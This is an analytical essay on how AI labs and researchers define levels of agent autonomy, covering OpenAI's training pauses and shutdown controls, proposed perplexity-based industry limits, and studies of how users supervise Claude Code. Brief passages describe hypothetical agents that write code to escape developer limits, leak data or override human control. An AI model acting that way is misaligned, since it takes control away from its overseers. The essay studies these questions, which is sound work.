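The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This requirement would apply whether or not a model had crossed a threshold, so it is broader than the halt in the 2025 framework.

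By November OpenAI was training its frontier models without internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and that they can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

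Most of these controls reduce a model's autonomy without changing its capability. They limit which systems it can reach and how long it can act before somebody intervenes.

Neither pause came from the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI attributed the first to the July attack and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating, the first time the company had called any model Critical. OpenAI began releasing Astra with stronger safeguards within about a week, roughly a month after it first suspected the danger. A Critical rating for self-improvement might also lead to a short delay, but one case in a different field is weak evidence.

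### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Companies would stop at the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed standard. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. OpenAI's own automated researcher is due later than that.

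Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Those limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Constantin reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the two men did not specify the exact threshold.

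They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Testers then look at the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the next two tokens, "flat" and "tyre", chances of 1/8 and 1/2. Its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a chance of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower perplexity is better because predicting text well often requires knowing facts and following an argument.

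Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 980 before dividing by the number of tokens. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their log-perplexities are 0.98 and 0.70. Only the second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's range. Companies could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead.

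Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning. This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's proposal includes other tests, which partly addresses the objection.

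Perplexity measures one kind of capability but not autonomy. A model has the same perplexity whether it answers one question or runs experiments for a week. Pachocki sees an advantage in a measure that works no matter how automated AI development becomes. But OpenAI could keep a model within an agreed perplexity limit, train it to plan and run experiments, and still end up with an automated researcher.

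## Do these schemes make full autonomy look like the natural end?

If a company ranks the stages of AI progress by how little human involvement they require, every reduction in that involvement looks like an advance, and full autonomy looks like the end point. Critics of such schemes argue that people will mistake more autonomy for more progress, even when the more autonomous system is no more useful. They also argue that a company's decision about how much to involve people will start to look like a prediction about where the technology is going.

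The claim that AI will become fully autonomous is separate from the claim that full autonomy is desirable. Someone could expect it and think it would be a disaster, or want it but doubt that anyone will build it. The criticism is strongest when a scheme suggests both that full autonomy is coming and that reaching it counts as success.

### Order, names and dates

Suppose a hospital is considering three ways to use AI in prescribing drugs:

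- The pharmacist sets the dose and the system checks it.
- The system proposes a dose and the pharmacist approves it.
- The system sets the dose by itself.

Suppose a hospital lists three options for how much of its pharmacists' work to automate. Without numbers, they are just options, and the hospital might use different ones for newborns and for adults with a headache. If it numbers them from 1 to 3, they start to look like a ranking, and calling the last one "full automation" makes the other two sound unfinished. If the hospital then writes "2028" beside the last one, managers may stop training pharmacists.

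Numbering the levels probably has the weakest of these effects. Hurricane categories run from 1 to 5, but a higher category doesn't suggest progress. Higher numbers suggest progress mainly when the people who wrote the list are trying to build what is at the top, as AI companies are.

The name of the top level can strengthen or weaken the impression that full autonomy is the natural end. "Full automation", SAE's term for level 5 cars, sounds like an accomplishment. "Observer", the top level in the scheme from Feng and colleagues, describes the user's remaining role and sounds less appealing. OpenAI's top level, "organizations", doesn't refer to autonomy.

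A date probably matters most in making a milestone look like the natural end, because staff, investors and rivals can plan around it. But a date only makes full autonomy look that way if the milestone is about autonomy. Anthropic's 2027 stage is defined mainly by how hard a problem Claude can solve, with little about whether it works alone.

The best evidence for these effects is historical. The Defense Science Board found that military planners had misused levels of autonomy as development milestones. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels for undersea vehicles, as saying that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. None of the critics discussed below tested the effects on readers, for example by giving engineers the same options with and without numbers and asking which they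 would build.

### Two axes instead of one

Ben Shneiderman mainly objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single scale, where a designer can increase one only by reducing the other. He treats them as separate axes, which gives four combinations of high and low control and automation.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Phone camera, lift |
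| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands. The user sees a preview of the picture, chooses the moment and can tap the screen to focus on something else. If the manufacturer removed the preview, the user would have less control, but the camera would be no more automatic.

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives pain medication after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation or control. A more automated device could choose doses using body sensors, but sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels. Another design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, and prevents an overdose by ignoring the trigger for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and limiting the total over a few hours.

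Shneiderman's preferred design combines the trigger with sensors and machine learning, which adjust the dose to the patient. It also explains to patients why it limits their medication, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of the devices. A scale that ranks devices higher the less humans are involved would put the device that ignores the patient's wishes above this one.

Shneiderman doesn't recommend combining high human control with high automation for everything. An airbag has to inflate automatically because a person couldn't decide in time, and people who play the piano usually want to do it themselves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review that adopts the same framework, distinguishes the risks of over-automation from those of over-control. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of over-automation, because its pilots weren't trained to override a system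 that the manual didn't mention, while a car that lets a drunk person drive is an example of too much human control.

The framework's weak point is that "human control" covers several different things. A researcher who gives an agent a goal on Monday and reads its report on Friday controls the goal and almost nothing else, and it isn't clear whether that counts as high control. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures for both axes.

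Data on Claude Code give the framework some support, since users do most of the planning and leave most of the execution to Claude. The people best able to direct the agent also got it to do more between instructions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical instruction from an expert in the task led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

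But the same data show some of the trade-off between control and automation that Shneiderman considers unnecessary, so good design may reduce the trade-off without removing it. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

### One request and five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues keep a single scale of five user roles. They use the example of a report on the economic impact of generative AI to show what changes from one role to the next.

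| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Plans the work and chooses the reports and data | Controls the whole process |
| 2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan, reads reports and tells the user when it hits a paywall | Edits the plan and keeps the data analysis | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
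| 3: Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for advice on sources and direction | Comments, perhaps asking to see the research questions before any data analysis | Can pause the agent and request changes |
| 4: Approver | Chooses the data and proposes a format for the report | Supplies passwords and accepts or rejects the format | Can respond when the agent is stuck or needs approval |
| 5: Observer | Does everything and works around any obstacle | Can read a log of its activity | Has only an emergency off-switch |

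The lower levels can suit capable agents too. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people trying to learn a skill. The approver role suits work with many small decisions, though users may start approving things without reading them. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. It could still make sense inside a sealed simulation, or for information so complex that a user would only introduce mistakes.

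"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" also proposes a way to make the lower levels binding. An outside body would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new environment. A company could then treat level 3 as a limit to keep rather than a stage to pass, and advertise the certificate as a guarantee that its agent consults people.

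The roles could also improve companies' danger thresholds. Suppose a company runs a safety test to see whether an agent can earn money by itself. One agent succeeds, while another fails only because it needs a user to click "approve". A pass-or-fail test would treat the two very differently, although they are almost equally dangerous if the user is willing to click.

The main problem is Feng and colleagues' suggested method for assigning levels. Testers first run the agent alone, then allow approvals, then advice, and so on, until its success rate reaches a threshold. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed. If the threshold is 80%, an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice is at level 3. If the developer then installs a better model that succeeds on 82% of tasks alone, the agent moves to level 5, even if it is still designed to ask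 for advice at every stage.

This test measures how much help an agent needs, while the paper defines autonomy by how much the agent's design involves the user. The test therefore links autonomy to capability again, although the paper tries to separate them. The paper describes the test as an early idea, and it would be fairly easy to fix, for instance by also recording how often the agent consults people when it could have carried on alone.

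### The case against building the top level

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as they hand control to an agent. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, define five levels by how much of a program the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that the developer wrote.
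3. The model chooses which tool to run and how.
4. The model decides whether to continue and what to do next.
5. The model writes and runs new code.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) examines 14 values using statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and the news. It finds that risk rises with autonomy for privacy, safety and security, while both benefits and risks rise for efficiency and helpfulness. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy, and many foreseeable harms.

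Their strongest argument concerns the step from level 4 to level 5. Up to level 4, the developer decides which functions exist and can stop an agent from leaking data by removing its ability to send messages. A level 5 agent writes its own code, so it may be able to create another way to send them.

Their main historical example is less relevant. In 1980 computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a very good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a weak reason to limit the autonomy of an agent that formats spreadsheets.

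It is also hard to tell which products Mitchell and colleagues would ban. Their list puts any agent that writes and runs new code at level 5, but elsewhere they specify code "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code writes and runs code, but by default it asks the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That setting would put it at level 4 or below in the scheme from Feng and colleagues. If the ban covers Claude Code, it would rule out one of the most successful kinds of AI product. A narrower ban would cover only agents that can escape the limits people set, which few companies would openly defend building. The narrower reading fits the argument better, since Mitchell and colleagues are worried about agents that can override human control.

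They don't think levels are the problem, and they recommend that the industry adopt clear levels of agent autonomy so that developers and users can understand the risks. Morris and colleagues likewise list risks beside each of their levels of autonomy. The best reply to critics of levels schemes is that nobody can propose a limit on full autonomy, or a rule that applies above level 3, without defining those terms.

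Mitchell and colleagues also reject full autonomy for AGI and say that people should always keep some control. A system built on that principle could still meet the many definitions of AGI that don't include autonomy, though perhaps not the one in OpenAI's charter.

### Is AGI itself the wrong goal?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to having any single overriding goal. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh co-wrote this paper too, so the two criticisms aren't fully independent.

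They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Three of them apply fairly directly to autonomy:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** a choice about what society should want passes for a technical matter.
- **Goal lottery:** a goal wins because of luck or incentives, without good scientific or social reasons.

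The other three are bad science, vagueness about what "general" means, and the exclusion of people and disciplines from setting goals.

As an example of how money can shape a goal, they cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to recognise AGI only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a definition that measures neither capability nor autonomy.

They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, and have more kinds of people choose them. Being specific isn't enough, because a specific goal can still be a stage on the way to full autonomy. OpenAI's research intern was a much clearer goal than AGI, but it belonged to a plan in which the next stage needs less human direction. Having several goals would do more to address the criticism. A company could aim for an agent that runs experiments overnight and also for a tool that helps researchers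 spot their own mistakes, without treating either as a step towards the other.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better account of AGI could avoid some of the traps, and that the levels from Morris and colleagues arguably do. But they argue that the term carries too much hype for careful definitions to fix. That is plausible, but for anyone who still wants an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI and which almost every AI company already claims to be doing.

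### The research intern on three scales

If full autonomy were a natural end, different scales should at least agree on which systems are closer to it. OpenAI's research intern is a useful test because OpenAI has described how the system shares work with people. Researchers give it well-defined tasks and often step in before it finishes.

None of the three schemes' creators has classified the intern, so the placements below are judgements based on their definitions.

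| Scale | Closest level | Why | Another defensible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | 4: innovators | It helps to produce new research, and OpenAI's document requires only "AI that can aid in invention" | 3, if an innovator has to supply the new idea itself |
| Google DeepMind's autonomy levels, 0 to 5 | 2: consultant | It does substantial work, but only when a researcher calls on it | 4, if the level depends on who leads once the task has begun |
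| User roles from Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 3: consultant | It does the task and the researcher gives direction | 4, if researchers only gave approvals, or 2, if they took over some of the work |

The same intern is one step from the top of OpenAI's scale and three steps from the top of Google DeepMind's. Its place on OpenAI's scale depends on the kind of result it helps produce, even if a person directs every experiment, while its place on Google DeepMind's depends on how the person and the AI share the work. The roles from Feng and colleagues depend on what the user does.

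The level names make comparison harder. "Consultant" ranks below "collaborator" in Google DeepMind's scheme but above it in Feng and colleagues' scheme, because the first names the AI's role and the second names the user's. Google DeepMind's consultant is a system that waits for someone to ask, while Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whom the agent asks for advice.

Under the testing method from Feng and colleagues, an agent's level also depends on the chosen success threshold and the length of the tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. With a threshold of 40%, they would have been at level 5 on those tasks and at a lower level on longer ones. With a threshold of 80%, they would have been below level 5 on both.

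"Full autonomy" means different things in these schemes, and their top levels are incompatible. Google DeepMind's level 5 requires a system that can judge when to consult people. An agent at Feng and colleagues' level 5 never consults anyone, and its user has no way to answer if it does. An agent that works alone for a month and then asks its user a question could reach the top of the first scale but not the second.

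OpenAI's next goal might even be a step down on Feng and colleagues' scheme, because Altman and Pachocki describe AI systems working "in tandem" with the company's researchers. Taken literally, that makes the researchers collaborators, which is level 2. AI would be doing more of the research, but people would be more closely involved than they are with the intern.

### How much freedom do people give agents?

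The autonomy people give an agent is often very different from the autonomy it could have. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people used Claude Code and of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

Half of Claude Code's turns, the periods between starting work and stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January. They became somewhat shorter afterwards, perhaps because many new users had joined.

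Users also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

The apparent contradiction in these figures could reflect a change in how users supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Assuming a typical session of four turns and independent interruptions, new users would interrupt in about 19% of sessions and experienced users in about 31%.

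Experienced users who interrupt agents more often don't necessarily supervise them more. Someone who stops approving actions gives up dozens of small checks, and a few interruptions may not replace them. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

Claude limited its own autonomy as well. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by agents that other companies had built. That is an upper estimate, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

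The study complicates the claim that risk grows with autonomy. On Claude's scales from 1 to 10, routine checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anyone who judged these agents by autonomy alone would worry more about the less risky one. These are different tasks, though, so Mitchell and colleagues could still be right that giving the medical agent more freedom would make it more dangerous.

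The results support the reply that lower levels of autonomy remain available. Even among experienced users, more than half of sessions had some manual approval. But Anthropic's default setting encouraged approvals, and users can choose lower levels only as long as the company offers them.

Anthropic's description of its findings illustrates the critics' point. It concludes, with some evidence, that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so users seem to have been giving existing models more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

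But the study also says the freedom people give models "lags behind what they can handle". "Lags" implies that people ought to catch up. A hospital that has a pharmacist check every dose isn't behind, because it may have decided that the check is worth the time even if the system could usually manage without it. The study has no numbered levels, which shows that a company can present more autonomy as the normal direction of progress without them.

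Anthropic sells agents, and it also advises regulators not to require a person to approve every action. Its own data reasonably support that advice, since routine approvals can become meaningless. Anthropic wants regulators to focus instead on whether people can notice a problem and intervene.

### Companies that describe another end

OpenAI answers the critics most directly in the June 2026 plan, where Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". This rejects only complete automation, so a company that automated 95% of its work and kept a few people to choose the goals would be consistent with the statement.

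OpenAI has therefore rejected the extreme without saying where it would stop. The same plan describes a research system that will "increasingly automate the research process itself" while remaining steerable and accountable. Neither OpenAI's five levels nor its research goals include a stopping point, such as a statement that people will always choose the research questions and approve the training of a new model.

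Microsoft has described a goal other than full autonomy. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI itself and capped the size of the models it could train. In November 2025, after those limits were gone, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence".

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejects the idea of a race to AGI. He wants very advanced systems that mostly specialise in one field, have "real restrictions on autonomy" and remain subordinate to people. His main example is a medical system that diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. Such a system could become far better at diagnosis while a doctor still decided on the treatment. Under this plan, AI can progress by solving harder problems without reducing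 the human role.

Parts of Suleyman's essay don't fit that description. He promises everyone an AI companion that will help them act and "get things done", which sounds much like the assistants that Google and OpenAI are selling. He also acknowledges that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that restricts its own systems could fall behind.

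Microsoft's products don't look very different from its rivals' so far. Microsoft Copilot began as an assistant that waits for instructions, and Feng and colleagues use the "copilot" idea to illustrate their lowest level of autonomy. But Microsoft has also marketed "autonomous agents" to businesses as a way to "scale your team". Mitchell and colleagues cite this marketing as an example of companies using the term loosely, because they think it describes systems that only answer a prompt. The marketing is older than Suleyman's essay, so it doesn't show that Microsoft broke a promise.

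Later statements from Microsoft's leaders are mixed on whether AI is heading toward full autonomy. In June, Suleyman expected AI to automate routine tasks without replacing office workers in the next 18 months (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). Meanwhile, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted people to treat AI agents like employees. In September, Nadella said that superintelligence must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Four days later, Euronews reported a warning from Suleyman in *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026).

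Nadella's two positions are compatible, since an employee can have a lot of freedom and still answer to a manager. But they don't settle how much an agent may do before it has to ask. Suleyman doesn't say which actions the restrictions on autonomy would cover or how long a system could work alone, so a customer can't tell from the essay whether a Microsoft agent would have less freedom than one from OpenAI.
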